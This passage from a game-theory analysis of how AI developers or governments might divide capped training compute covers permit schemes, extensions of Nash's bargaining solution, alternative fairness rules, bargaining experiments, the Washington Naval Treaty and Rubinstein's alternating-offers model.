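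However, trade would leave all the compute with one developer. That is efficient by the model's standards, but people who fear concentrated power would be unlikely to consider it a success. With the diminishing returns of the original worked model, trade would instead move the permits towards an equal split.

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, published by the World Economic Forum in 2026, Christoph suggests requiring permits for high-stakes training runs and capping the total compute that developers may use for them in a given period. Independent evaluators would rate each developer's safeguards, and safer developers would need fewer permits for the same amount of compute. The regulator would auction permits, spend some of the revenue on audits and evaluation in countries that lack them, and enforce the system through random audits and escalating penalties.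 Christoph's model is the European Union's carbon market, where regulators at first issued too many permits and prices crashed. Emissions covered by the scheme have since fallen by about 47%.

The risk weighting gives developers a financial reason to invest in safety, which a plain cap doesn't, but it also means the scheme doesn't strictly cap compute. If a developer's rating halved the permits it needed, it could use twice as much compute with the same permits, so the evaluators' judgement would matter as much as the meter readings. Christoph acknowledges other difficulties, including how to define a high-stakes run and how to stop developers from splitting one run into several smaller ones.

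Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose capping only inference, the computation a finished model does to answer users, and not training. They fear that a cap covering development would be harsh, unrealistic and bad for research. They add that inference brings in most of the revenue and accounts for an outsized part of AI's emissions. They aim to save energy and to help smaller companies, which could sell the permits they didn't need. Companies would receive permits free, to give them less reason to move abroad, and could save unused ones for later years.

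In their model, a company that uses x FLOP pays a cost of a for each one, and its performance falls short by x^(−k), where a higher k means that performance improves faster with compute. It chooses x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). If permits trade at a price of b per FLOP, it chooses

x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

If k is 1 and a permit costs as much as the computation, the company uses 29% less. Bornstein and Bedi present the reduction as proof that their system works, but it follows almost immediately from charging a price. More interestingly, the formula doesn't include the number of free permits a company receives, so that number affects whether the company buys or sells permits but not how much it computes. Free permits are therefore a form of side payment, and a negotiation over who gets them is a negotiation over money.

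The proposal would do little about the danger that a training cap is meant to reduce. Expensive inference might even lead companies to move chips into training. The cap on inference is also loose, because each company's allocation grows with its output. Total use could keep rising unless the regulator tightened the efficiency standard fast enough.

*AI 2040* combines permits with a limit on growth. According to passages quoted in the review *Plan A by AI 2040*, participating countries would let total production of robots and compute grow at most fourfold each year. By 2032 the United States would have caps of 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion Nvidia H100 chips, and a robot permit would cost around $200,000. The reviewer would expect an even higher price. Growiec and colleagues' policy survey also includes state-issued permits for compute and robots, but as a way to spread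 the gains from AI more widely. None of these schemes sets a fixed cap on each developer's training compute, so developers that wanted to trade such caps would have to adapt the schemes.

### Nash's solution without convexity

If the parties reject all these devices, theorists can still extend Nash's solution to sets that aren't convex, but they have to give something up.

Kaneko (1980), in *An extension of the Nash bargaining problem*, dropped the requirement of a single answer. Kaneko's rule selects every deal with the highest product, so it selects both of the drafts described earlier. This respects symmetry, since treating the parties alike gives no reason to prefer (4, 1) to (1, 4), but the parties still have to choose between them.

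Zhou (1997), in *The Nash Bargaining Theory with Non-Convex Problems*, kept the requirement of a single answer but dropped symmetry. As Xu and Yoshihara explain, Zhou showed that a rule must select a deal with the highest weighted product if it always gives both parties a gain, ignores irrelevant alternatives, and doesn't depend on payoff scales when the set is convex. If several deals tie, the theorem doesn't determine which one the rule selects, so two mediators could follow Zhou's conditions with equal weights and recommend different drafts.

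Conley and Wilkie (1996), in *An Extension of the Nash Bargaining Solution to Nonconvex Problems*, kept both the single answer and symmetry. Their rule works in three steps:

1. Pretend that lotteries are available and find Nash's solution.
2. Draw a straight line to it from the disagreement point.
3. Select the last point on the line that the parties can reach without lotteries.

For the two drafts, the line runs from (0, 0) to (2.5, 2.5), and the last point on it that the parties can reach is (1, 1). To get there, they would have to sign one of the drafts and then throw away three-quarters of the larger gain. Xu and Yoshihara give a more extreme example, with possible gains of (1, 36), (36, 1) and (2, 18). The rule selects (2, 2), although (2, 18) would give the second party nine times as much without reducing the first party's gain. Conley and Wilkie also replace the axiom of irrelevant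 alternatives with a requirement that losing options never benefits a party if lotteries over the remaining options could still produce the old deal.

Qin and colleagues still require a single answer and keep all of Nash's axioms except symmetry, but they restrict the bargaining problems to which the theorem applies. They take the logarithm of each party's gain, which turns Nash's product into a sum. A tie for the largest sum is possible only if the frontier, redrawn in logarithms, has a dent or a straight stretch. They call a problem log-convex if its redrawn frontier has neither, and prove that the axioms then determine a unique solution for any given bargaining weights. They also prove that if the theorem is extended to even one more problem of the otherwise well-behaved kind they study, uniqueness fails for some weights.

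On a smooth frontier, a problem passes the test if each further 1% gain for one party means a larger percentage loss for the other. The model in which the leader takes the market passes, whether the alternative to a deal is a race or no training by either developer. In the no-training case, when developer 1 gains 1%, developer 2 loses x₁/x₂ percent, which is 1% at equal caps and 2% when developer 1 has twice the compute. A problem that offers only a choice between two drafts fails the test.

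Qin and colleagues' own example is a pair of firms that divide a market without side payments. At a price of p they can sell 20 − p units, and each unit costs the first firm nothing and the second firm 10. The highest profit the first firm can get when the second gets π₂ is

π₁ = 100 − π₂ − 3(5π₂)^(2/3)

The first firm could earn 100 alone and the second 25 alone. A coin toss between these outcomes would give them expected profits of 50 and 12.5. If they instead divide the market so that the second firm earns 12.5, the first earns only about 40, because some production has moved to the higher-cost firm. So the set of feasible profits isn't convex, but it is log-convex. If both firms would earn nothing without a deal, Nash's solution gives the second firm about 11.9, and Conley and Wilkie's rule gives it about 11.2.

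| Approach | What it gives up | Does it give a single answer? | Result for gains of (4, 1) or (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaneko | The requirement of a single answer | Not if products tie | Both |
| Zhou | Symmetry | Yes, but the theorem doesn't settle ties | Either one, with equal weights |
| Conley and Wilkie | Full efficiency and irrelevant alternatives | Yes | (1, 1) |
| Qin and colleagues | Symmetry, and sets that aren't log-convex | Yes, for given weights | Doesn't apply |

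Later papers propose ways to break the ties. In *On Iterated Nash Bargaining Solutions*, Qin, Tan and Wong (2023) maximize several products in turn, each with different weights. For the two drafts, a second round that gave the leader more weight would select (4, 1), so the tie-breaker favours whichever party that round weights more heavily. Xu and Yoshihara have proposed a more even-handed method, which compares each party's gain with the most that party could get. Among gains of (3, 12), (6, 6) and (9, 4), whose products are all 36, it selects (6, 6), where the worse-off party gets half of its maximum instead of a third. But it can't choose between (4, 1) and (1, 4), which are equally lopsided.

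Kaneko's rule is probably the most useful for negotiators with only a few drafts. Qin and colleagues warn that finding the largest product is a way to compute Nash's solution, not a definition of it, so having the largest product doesn't by itself make a draft the Nash solution. Kaneko's theorem justifies choosing the top draft when it has a clear lead. If two drafts tie, the negotiators must again toss a coin or pay someone.

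## Other rules for dividing a cap, and which rules people follow

Negotiators who reject Nash's solution could use another rule. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of its best possible gain. An egalitarian rule gives the parties equal gains, and a utilitarian rule picks the deal with the largest total payoff. Negotiators who distrust payoff calculations could cut everyone's compute by the same percentage.

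For two identical developers in the worked model, all these rules set each developer's cap at one-sixth. The rules give different caps when the developers differ, so suppose again that developer 2 has chips for only 0.10 units of compute. Suppose also that neither can train without a deal, as under a mutual veto over chips, so the disagreement point is (0, 0).

### Computing the caps

For the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a party's best possible gain is the most it could get from a deal that leaves the other no worse off than having no deal. Developer 1 could get 0.385 by training alone with one-third. Developer 2 could get 0.9 × √0.10 = 0.285 by training alone with all its chips. The two payoffs must stand in the same ratio as these maximums. Both developers face the same risk of disaster, so the ratio of their payoffs is √(x₁/x₂), which gives

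x₁/x₂ = (0.385/0.285)² ≈ 1.83

At this ratio both developers gain from more compute until developer 2 runs out of chips. The caps are therefore 0.183 and 0.10, and each developer gets about 80% of its maximum.

Under the egalitarian rule, equal gains require equal compute. Both developers would like to go up to one-sixth, but developer 2 has to stop at 0.10. Developer 1 must stop there too and leave chips idle, because using more would benefit it and harm developer 2.

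The utilitarian rule maximizes (0.9 − x₁)(√x₁ + √0.10). Setting the derivative to zero gives 3x₁ + 0.632√x₁ = 0.9, so developer 1's cap is 0.205.

Equal percentage cuts need a starting point, and the natural one is the compute the developers would use in a race, 0.30 and 0.10. If both cut their compute by the same percentage, their payoffs also change by the same percentage, so they agree on how deep the cut should be. Both want a total of one-third, which means cutting by a sixth, to 0.25 and 0.083.

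| Rule | Cap on developer 1 | Cap on developer 2 | Payoff of developer 1 | Payoff of developer 2 | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.253 | 0.253 | 20% |
| Nash | 0.180 | 0.100 | 0.305 | 0.228 | 28% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.183 | 0.100 | 0.307 | 0.227 | 28% |
| Utilitarian | 0.205 | 0.100 | 0.315 | 0.220 | 30% |
| Equal percentage cuts | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.333 | 0.192 | 33% |

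Developer 1's cap is two and a half times as high under the last rule as under the first. The choice also affects the rest of the world, since the risk of disaster ranges from 20% to 33% across the rules.

### When the alternative is a race

The dispute nearly disappears if the developers would otherwise race. Without a deal, developer 1 then gets 0.329 and developer 2 gets 0.190. Among efficient deals, both gain only if developer 1's cap is between 0.243 and 0.252, so any rule that leaves neither developer worse off than racing must set the cap within this narrow range.

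| Rule | Cap on developer 1 | Cap on developer 2 | Gain of developer 1 | Gain of developer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.248 | 0.086 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.248 | 0.086 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| Egalitarian | 0.249 | 0.084 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Utilitarian, if neither may lose | 0.243 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.011 |
| Equal percentage cuts | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.005 | 0.003 |

The utilitarian rule doesn't depend on the disagreement point, so on its own it would still give 0.205 and 0.10. Developer 1 does better by racing, so it would refuse unless developer 2 made a side payment. The table therefore shows the largest total payoff that leaves neither developer worse off than racing, which gives the whole gain to developer 2.

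Negotiators who expect a race shouldn't spend much time arguing about these formulas, because an error in estimating the race would probably change the caps more than switching formulas would.

### What each rule assumes

All the rules in the next table treat identical parties alike, and all except equal percentage cuts normally produce efficient deals. They differ in what else they guarantee and in when they produce a single answer.

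| Rule | Main properties | When it gives a single answer | Must payoffs be comparable between parties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Doesn't depend on payoff scales; ignores irrelevant alternatives | The feasible set is closed, bounded and convex, and some deal benefits both | No |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Doesn't depend on payoff scales; new options can't hurt a party if its opponent's best payoff stays the same | The same conditions, though convexity is needed only for efficiency | No |
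| Egalitarian | Ignores irrelevant alternatives; new options never hurt anyone | The feasible set is closed and bounded, and some deal gives both the same positive gain | Yes |
| Utilitarian | Ignores irrelevant alternatives, apart from ties; may leave a party worse off than no deal | The set is closed and bounded, and only one deal has the largest total | Yes |
| Equal percentage cuts | Preserves the parties' relative positions | The parties agree on a baseline and on the percentage | No, but their compute must be |

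The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules assume less than Nash's about the shape of the set of possible deals. Both choose the furthest point in the set along a straight line from the disagreement point, and a closed, bounded set of any shape has only one such point. But that point can be a bad deal. If there are only a few draft treaties to choose from, the line may miss all of them, and the furthest point is then the disagreement point, which means no deal.

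The utilitarian rule can fail to select a single division even on a convex set. If compute had no diminishing returns, the worked model's frontier would be a straight line on which the payoffs add up to 0.25. The rule would set total compute at 0.5 but would not determine how to divide it.

Whether a rule compares payoffs between parties affects what each side would want to claim. In the case where neither developer can train without a deal, suppose developer 1 persuades the mediator that everything matters twice as much to it, doubling all its payoffs. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions don't change. Under the egalitarian rule, developer 1 now needs less compute for an equal gain, so its cap falls from 0.10 to 0.025. Under the utilitarian rule, its cap rises from 0.205 to 0.267, and developer 2's falls to 0.067. A government would therefore exaggerate its stakes to a utilitarian mediator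 and understate them to an egalitarian one.

Under the egalitarian rule, additional options never hurt anyone, an advantage that bears on export controls. In 1977 Ehud Kalai proved that it is the only rule with this property among those that depend only on the gains, treat the parties alike, and never choose a deal when another would give both parties more. Suppose developer 2 gets enough chips to train with one-third, as developer 1 can, while the disagreement point stays at (0, 0). Developer 1's payoff rises from 0.253 to 0.272 under the egalitarian rule, but falls from above 0.30 to 0.272 under the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and utilitarian rules. A leader would therefore want to relax its export controls under the egalitarian rule and keep them under the other three.

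Developers can sometimes agree to equal percentage cuts when they can't agree to a common cap. In the earlier example of a cautious and a less cautious developer, the less cautious one refused every common cap, but it would accept equal percentage cuts of up to 22% from the 0.3125 and 0.0625 that the two would use in a race. They would still disagree about the percentage, since the less cautious developer would prefer 11% and the cautious one 91%.

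Developers can also manipulate the baseline. In the earlier example, where the two developers' racing compute is 0.30 and 0.10, developer 1 could raise its compute to 0.37 just before the baseline date. Equal percentage cuts to a total of one-third would then leave developer 2 with a cap of 0.071, and it would do better by racing.

### AI firms sharing revenue

*Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) compares several of these rules for dividing AI revenue rather than compute. In the paper, one firm builds a general-purpose model and a specialist firm adapts it to a particular market. The two firms first agree how to share the revenue, and if they can't agree, both get nothing. The general firm then decides how good to make its model, and the specialist decides how much to improve it.

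Suppose each firm's cost grows with the square of the improvement it makes, and the specialist's costs are four times as high. The paper's formulas then give the general firm the following shares of revenue:

| Rule | Share of the general firm |
|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 62% |
| Nash | 69% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 76% |
| Utilitarian | 80% |

The finished product performs about 19% better under the utilitarian rule than under the egalitarian one, because more of the revenue goes to the firm that can improve it cheaply. Customers would care about that difference, but they take no part in the negotiation. Laufer and colleagues suggest that a rule meant to serve society would have to count the interests of customers and other outsiders as well as those of the two firms. The same is true of a rule for compute caps, except that outsiders would usually want the one that leads to the least compute.

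In this model, even a specialist that could dictate the terms would leave the general firm 43% of the revenue, because the general firm would otherwise have no reason to invest. A developer that could dictate compute caps would have no such reason to share. In the worked model, it would set its own compute at one-third and its rival's at zero, because the rival's compute only adds to the danger.

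Laufer and colleagues present these rules as recommendations and don't claim that firms follow them. They also compare the rules one at a time, as though both firms had already accepted the same rule.

### When each side insists on its own rule

Two parties who both want a fair agreement can fail to reach one because they disagree about what is fair. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem with software agents that learn separately and then have to cooperate.

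Their simplest game has two options. If both agents choose the first, they get 4 and 1. If both choose the second, they get 2 each, and if their choices differ, they get nothing. The utilitarian rule favours the first option, which has a total of 5. The egalitarian rule favours the second. Nash's solution is to toss a coin between them, for expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5. All three rules are impartial, so two agents who follow different rules can end up with nothing even if neither is selfish.

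In a more complicated game, the agents collect coins on a grid. Some coins require both agents to arrive together and benefit one agent more than the other. The agent that benefits less can make up the difference by sometimes taking a coin alone. The researchers scored each pair on a scale where 0 means that cooperation failed and 1 means the best possible result under at least one of the rules.

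- Two agents that both maximized the total scored 0.82.
- Two agents that both disliked inequality scored 0.95.
- With one agent of each kind, the score was 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 when the agents swapped rules.

The two mixed pairs presumably differed so much because each agent in the bad pair held the rule that favoured itself, while each agent in the good pair was willing to accept less than its partner would have conceded. Real negotiators are likely to resemble the bad pair, since people tend to be persuaded by principles that favour them. The agents also sometimes mistook a partner's different idea of fairness for cheating and punished it.

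Stastny and colleagues then gave some agents a list of acceptable rules and let them switch when they noticed that their partner was following a different one. In the arrangement that had scored 0.12, making the second agent flexible raised the score to 0.69. But an agent that accepts either rule will follow the one its stubborn partner insists on, so each side has a reason to look stubborn.

The same could happen with caps. Suppose neither developer can train without a deal, developer 1 insists on equal percentage cuts, and developer 2 insists on equal gains. If neither gives way, both get zero, although developer 1 would get 0.253 even under developer 2's rule. A mutual veto thus greatly increases what the developers can gain from a deal, but also gives them much more to disagree about.

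### What people do in the laboratory

Experiments on bargaining mostly favour equal division over Nash's solution, though what people equalize depends on what they know.

*Two-person bargaining* (Nydegger and Owen, 1974) reports perhaps the cleanest test. Nydegger and Owen paired 60 male students and had ten pairs bargain face to face in each of three situations. In the first, the pairs could share a dollar if they agreed how to divide it, and all ten split it equally. In the second, one player could receive at most 60 cents. Nash's solution is still an equal split, while Kalai–Smorodinsky gives that player only 37.5 cents. All ten pairs in this situation also split the dollar equally.

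The third situation tested whether payoff scales matter. Each pair divided 60 poker chips, each worth two cents to the first player and one cent to the second. Nash's solution gives each player 30 chips, worth 60 cents to the first and 30 cents to the second. All ten pairs gave 20 chips to the first player and 40 to the second, so that each earned 40 cents. No pair followed the utilitarian rule, which would give all 60 chips to the first player. The egalitarian rule predicts what all 30 pairs did across the three situations.

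Nydegger and Owen treated money as an exact measure of payoffs, but a second cent may be worth less than the first. Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf avoided this problem in a 1979 experiment, which *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) describes. Their players divided 100 lottery tickets, each of which gave its holder a 1% chance of winning their own prize. A player's expected payoff is then proportional to their number of tickets, whatever their attitude to risk. In eleven pairs both players knew both prizes, and in eight pairs each player knew only their own. The last four columns of the table give player 1's tickets minus player 2's.

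| Prizes of players 1 and 2 | Most tickets player 2 could have | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Average when both knew both prizes | Average when each knew only their own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 and $1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $1 and $1 | 60 | 0 | 25 | 1.9 | −1.3 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 34.6 | −2.5 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | 60 | 0 | 25 | 21.6 | 2.5 |

Nash's solution very accurately predicts how players divide the tickets when they don't know each other's prizes. When they do, the player with the smaller prize gets many more tickets than the other player, but the lead is smaller than the 50 tickets needed to equalize expected winnings.

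The success in the last column was misleading. In some games in Roth and Malouf's 1982 experiment, player 1 had to give up two chips for each one player 2 received. Nash's solution then predicts 75 chips for player 1 and 37.5 for player 2. Players who didn't know what the other's chips were worth still divided them almost equally, with average differences of only 2 to 7 chips. Players in the earlier games had apparently also split the visible objects equally, which happened to match Nash's solution.

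People don't always choose equality, however. In another of Roth and Malouf's games, the players could equalize their chances of winning their prizes only by lowering the first player's chance from 60% to 30%, the same as the second player's. Seventeen of 19 pairs chose 60% and 30%. That choice departs from the strict egalitarian rule but fits a version that chooses the efficient deal in which the worse-off party gains most.

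*Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) reviews a follow-up with prizes of $20 and $5, in which the effect of knowing the prizes depended mainly on whether the player with the $5 prize knew both. That player can use the information to argue for more tickets. Roth and Schoumaker's broader explanation is that bargainers settle on what they expect each other to accept, and that different expectations can sustain different deals in the same game. If so, a precedent or an obvious round number could influence negotiators more than any axiom.

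*On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* (Navarro and Veszteg, 2020) reports a much larger test, with 210 participants in Paris and Tokyo. Pairs had five minutes to divide 150 imaginary hens, whose eggs they could sell for real money. Over twelve rounds, the researchers varied how many eggs each player's hens laid, the taxes on them, and how many hens each player would keep without a deal. Pairs reached agreement 86% of the time, and 99% of the agreements divided all the hens.

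The table below shows how often each rule predicted the deal exactly, and how far off its predictions were on average. Several rules can predict the same deal, so the percentages add up to more than 100. "Deal-me-out" gives both players equal payoffs unless one would do better without a deal. In that case, that player gets exactly what it would have had without a deal, and the other gets the rest.

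| Rule | Exact matches | Average distance from the deals |
|---|---|---|
| Equal payoffs | 45.5% | 20.6 |
| Deal-me-out | 43.0% | 11.7 |
| Nash | 27.7% | 17.3 |
| Egalitarian (equal gains) | 24.4% | 15.2 |
| Payoffs in proportion to those without a deal | 19.3% | 23.0 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 12.7% | 17.3 |

The rule based on proportions is the closest to equal percentage cuts. In the worked model, the two are identical if the alternative to an agreement is a race, because equal percentage cuts in compute then raise both payoffs by the same percentage. The rule based on proportions does badly in the experiment, as do the two rules that theorists use most.

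Some players even accepted equal payoffs when they would have earned more by walking away. When an equal split gave the favoured player 17% less than they would have had without a deal, 32% of agreements still divided the money equally. That share fell to about 19% when the loss was 44%, and to zero when it was 62%. In the worked model with a race as the alternative, equal payoffs would give developer 1 about 23% less than it would get without a deal. Some students accepted a loss that large for the sake of fairness, but their average earnings in Paris were only about 11 euros, and a government seems very unlikely to do the same with its lead in AI.

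Deal-me-out is a more plausible guess at how developers would set caps. If neither developer can train without a deal, it gives each a cap of 0.10. If the alternative is a race, developer 1 gets only the 0.329 it would get from racing, and the caps are 0.243 and 0.090.

The experiment also suggests that theorists overestimate leverage. When players divide a fixed number of hens, Nash's solution gives a player half a hen more for every extra hen they would keep without a deal. The effect in the experiment was usually equivalent to about 0.1 of a hen, rising to about 0.3 in the most unequal situations. A country might therefore gain less from tighter export controls or a sabotage threat than the earlier calculations imply. Its rival might refuse a deal that looks unequal. In 64% of the pairs that failed to agree, the player with the weaker alternative had turned down an offer that was better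 than nothing but less than their partner would get.

Navarro and Veszteg conclude that the evidence supports efficiency, symmetry and independence of irrelevant alternatives, but contradicts independence of payoff scale. For compute caps, the most important finding may be that agreements depend on what bargainers can see. Negotiators could count FLOP but would have only a vague idea of each other's payoffs, so the experiments suggest they would agree on equal caps or another simple ratio of FLOP.

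### The Washington Naval Treaty

Governments have negotiated a similar cap before. At the Washington conference of 1921–22, the leading naval powers limited the total tonnage of their battleships and battlecruisers. The US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed about 500,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 300,000 for Japan. This 5:5:3 ratio roughly matched the strength of the existing fleets, according to the reference publisher EBSCO.

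The ratio is therefore close to what equal percentage cuts would give. Equal tonnage would have been a simpler rule, but it applied only between the two strongest powers. Japan argued for 10:10:7 instead of 10:10:6, a difference of about 50,000 tons on Hughes's figures. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), an American naval commentary, dismisses this dispute as a "cloud of dust" that hid Japan's real objective.

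That objective was to keep American and British bases away from Japan. In return for accepting the lower ratio, Japan's chief delegate, the navy minister Katō Tomosaburō, obtained a ban on further fortification of islands that the three powers held in the Pacific. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, Katō overruled angry naval officers in his own delegation, citing good relations with the United States and the state of Japan's finances. Japan and Britain also each kept a battleship they particularly valued, which the U.S. Naval Institute counts as part of the bargain.

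The ban on fortifications was an efficient side payment. According to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, Hughes expected Congress to refuse money for major bases in Guam and the Philippines anyway. The United States therefore gave up something it was unlikely to build, while Japan gained naval dominance in the western Pacific. A compute treaty could include a similar exchange if the leading country valued its export controls less than its rival valued their removal. Anyone who looked only at the ratio of caps would then misjudge which side had done better.

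Whether the treaty fits Nash's solution is harder to judge, because the answer depends on what each government expected from an unlimited building race. The United States had far more industrial capacity than Japan, which suggests a ratio worse for Japan than 5:3, but Congress's reluctance to spend suggests a better one. An analyst could choose payoffs to fit almost any rule. Equal percentage cuts give a prediction that historians can check against the tonnage of the day, and it is about right.

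The signatories respected the limits and extended them in the London Naval Treaty of 1930, according to the online entry *Washington Naval Treaty*. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave, and the Washington treaty expired at the end of 1936. By then, navies had begun building battleships again.

Isoroku Yamamoto, who later commanded Japan's fleet in the Second World War, had argued for staying in the treaty. He had seen American factories while serving at the embassy in Washington, and he believed the treaty's 5:3 ratio was better for Japan than a race, in which the United States could outbuild it by much more. Officers who resented the inferior ratio eventually prevailed. Much like the players in Paris and Tokyo, they preferred no deal to an unequal one.

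## Offers, delay and private information

Nash's axioms identify a deal but don't specify how negotiators would reach it. Haggling can lead to the same deal if each side knows the other's payoffs, both lose from delay, and neither can commit to a position beforehand. Negotiators over compute caps could probably count only on both sides losing from delay.

### Rubinstein's alternating offers

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, analysed a game in which two players divide a pie of size 1:

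1. Player 1 proposes a division.
2. Player 2 accepts, which ends the game, or rejects.
3. After a rejection, one round passes and player 2 makes a proposal, which player 1 can accept or reject. They continue to take turns for as long as necessary.

Both players value a share less the later they receive it. Each round of delay multiplies its value by δ₁ for player 1 and by δ₂ for player 2. These discount factors lie between 0 and 1, and a more patient player has a higher one.

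Almost any division can be a Nash equilibrium of this game. If player 2 vows to refuse anything below 90%, player 1 can do no better than to offer 90%. But player 2 would break that vow if offered 85%, because with a discount factor of 0.9, getting 90% in the next round is worth only 81% now. Rubinstein therefore looked for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's plan is its best choice at every point in the game, including points the players never expect to reach.

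In such an equilibrium, a proposer offers just enough to make the other player indifferent between accepting and waiting. Let x be player 1's share when it proposes and y its share when player 2 proposes. Then:

1 − x = δ₂(1 − y)

y = δ₁x

Solving the two equations gives x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂). If both discount factors are 0.9, player 1 proposes to keep 52.6% and player 2 accepts at once. If player 2's discount factor drops to 0.8, player 1 keeps 71.4%.

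*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) reproduces Avner Shaked and John Sutton's short proof that no other equilibrium exists. Suppose both players have the same discount factor δ, and let M be the most and m the least that a proposer gets in any equilibrium. A player who rejects an offer proposes next and would then get at most M, so that player accepts anything above δM now. The current proposer can therefore keep at least 1 − δM. The player who rejects would also get at least m, so that player never accepts less than δm, and the current proposer keeps at most 1 − δm. Together, m ≥ 1 − δM and M ≤ 1 − δm imply that m is at least 1/(1 + δ) and M is at most 1/(1 + δ). Since m cannot exceed M, both equal 1/(1 + δ).

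If the two identical developers in the worked model bargain over caps and neither trains until they agree, the responder's payoff is δ times the proposer's, where δ is the discount factor. With δ = 0.9, the caps are 0.184 for the proposer and 0.149 for the responder. With δ = 0.99, they are 0.168 and 0.165, so the advantage of proposing first nearly disappears.

The result depends on details that look minor. If the players can divide a dollar only into whole cents, and their discount factor is above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium. Negotiators who considered only round numbers such as 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP could face the same problem. And if each round costs the players fixed amounts instead of a percentage, and player 1's cost is lower, player 1 gets the whole pie.

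### Why frequent offers lead to Nash's solution

*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) connected this game to Nash's solution. It studied two reasons to settle: impatience and the risk that talks will break down for some outside reason.

The connection is easiest to see with the risk of breakdown. Suppose each rejection carries a probability p that the talks collapse, leaving the players with payoffs b₁ and b₂. Let (u₁, u₂) be the deal that player 1 would propose and (v₁, v₂) the deal that player 2 would propose. The indifference equations become:

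v₁ − b₁ = (1 − p)(u₁ − b₁)

u₂ − b₂ = (1 − p)(v₂ − b₂)

Together they imply that (u₁ − b₁)(u₂ − b₂) equals (v₁ − b₁)(v₂ − b₂), so the two proposals have the same product of gains. Both proposals lie on the frontier, and if the feasible set is convex, the point with the largest product lies between them. As p approaches zero, both proposals converge to Nash's solution.

When players are impatient, the same thing happens as the time between offers shrinks, but each player's bargaining weight is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is its discount rate per unit of time. If developer 1 discounts the future at 5% a year and developer 2 at 10%, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. For otherwise identical developers that can't train without a deal, these weights give the caps of 0.222 and 0.111 computed earlier.

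A bargainer can become more patient by preparing for delay. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, gives the example of Margaret Thatcher, whose government had stockpiled a year's worth of coal before it confronted the miners' union. A country that expected its rival to withhold chips during talks could stockpile them beforehand. A company that had to raise money within months would be in a weak position, however good its models were.

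### Stalemate, breakdown and walking away

What happens "without a deal" can mean at least three things. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky stress the need to choose the proper disagreement point, and Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein set out how each enters the calculation:

- The stalemate payoff is what a party receives while the talks drag on. It belongs in the disagreement point if impatience is the main reason to settle.
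- The breakdown payoff is what a party gets if an outside event ends the talks. It belongs in the disagreement point if the risk of such an event is the main reason.
- An outside option is what a party gets by walking away. It makes no difference unless it beats what the party would get from the deal anyway. If it does, that party gets exactly the value of its outside option, and the other gets the rest.

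When both impatience and breakdown matter, the disagreement payoff is an average of the first two. If λ is the rate at which breakdowns occur and ρᵢ is party i's discount rate, it is:

(ρᵢ × stalemate payoff + λ × breakdown payoff) / (ρᵢ + λ)

An outside option that is worse than the current deal has little influence, because a threat to take it is not believable. An employee who earns 100 and has another offer at 80 would lose 20 by quitting over a refused pay rise.

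If developers keep training while they negotiate, the race is their stalemate outcome. If they suspend training during the talks, the race becomes an outside option. To compare the two cases, we can treat the worked model's payoffs as yearly payoffs and again assume that developer 2 has chips for only 0.10.

| During the talks | Cap on developer 1 | Cap on developer 2 | Payoff of developer 1 | Payoff of developer 2 |
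|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 0.248 | 0.086 | 0.332 | 0.195 |
| Both race, and an incident could set off mutual sabotage | 0.195 | 0.100 | 0.311 | 0.223 |
| Neither trains, but either can walk away and race | 0.243 | 0.090 | 0.329 | 0.200 |
| Neither trains, and neither can walk away | 0.180 | 0.100 | 0.305 | 0.228 |

The sabotage row assumes that both discount rates equal the rate of breakdown, which puts the disagreement point halfway between the race payoffs and zero. Sabotage can have this effect even if nobody plans it, as long as an accident might trigger it. This risk helps the developer with less to lose.

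Developer 1 loses very little from a pause during the talks, provided it can still walk away. But the pause changes what gives a developer leverage. When identical developers race while they talk, a higher racing payoff gets a developer a better deal. If both have paused, raising that payoff from 0.25 to 0.26 does not improve the deal, because 0.26 is still less than the 0.272 the developer would get from it. A pause would therefore give developers less reason to strengthen their position for a race.

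The race may also change during long talks. Cramton and Tracy (1994), in *Wage Bargaining with Time-Varying Threats*, studied strikes in which the cost of the dispute changes, for example as the strike fund runs out or the firm hires replacements. They found that the long-run threat largely determines the wage. A laggard whose chip supply is growing should therefore get a better deal than its current position alone would earn it. Suppose developer 2 has a discount factor of 0.9 a year and will have plenty of chips in a year, when it can expect caps of one-sixth. Waiting would give it an average payoff of 0.264, so it would refuse a permanent deal worth 0.195 today.

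Talks can also stall when the parties can reward or punish each other between offers. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) let two players bargain over a yearly surplus of 1 and play another game after every rejected offer. In one example, this game is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 0 if both compete and 0.4 if both hold back. If only one competes, that player gets 0.6 and the other gets −0.2.

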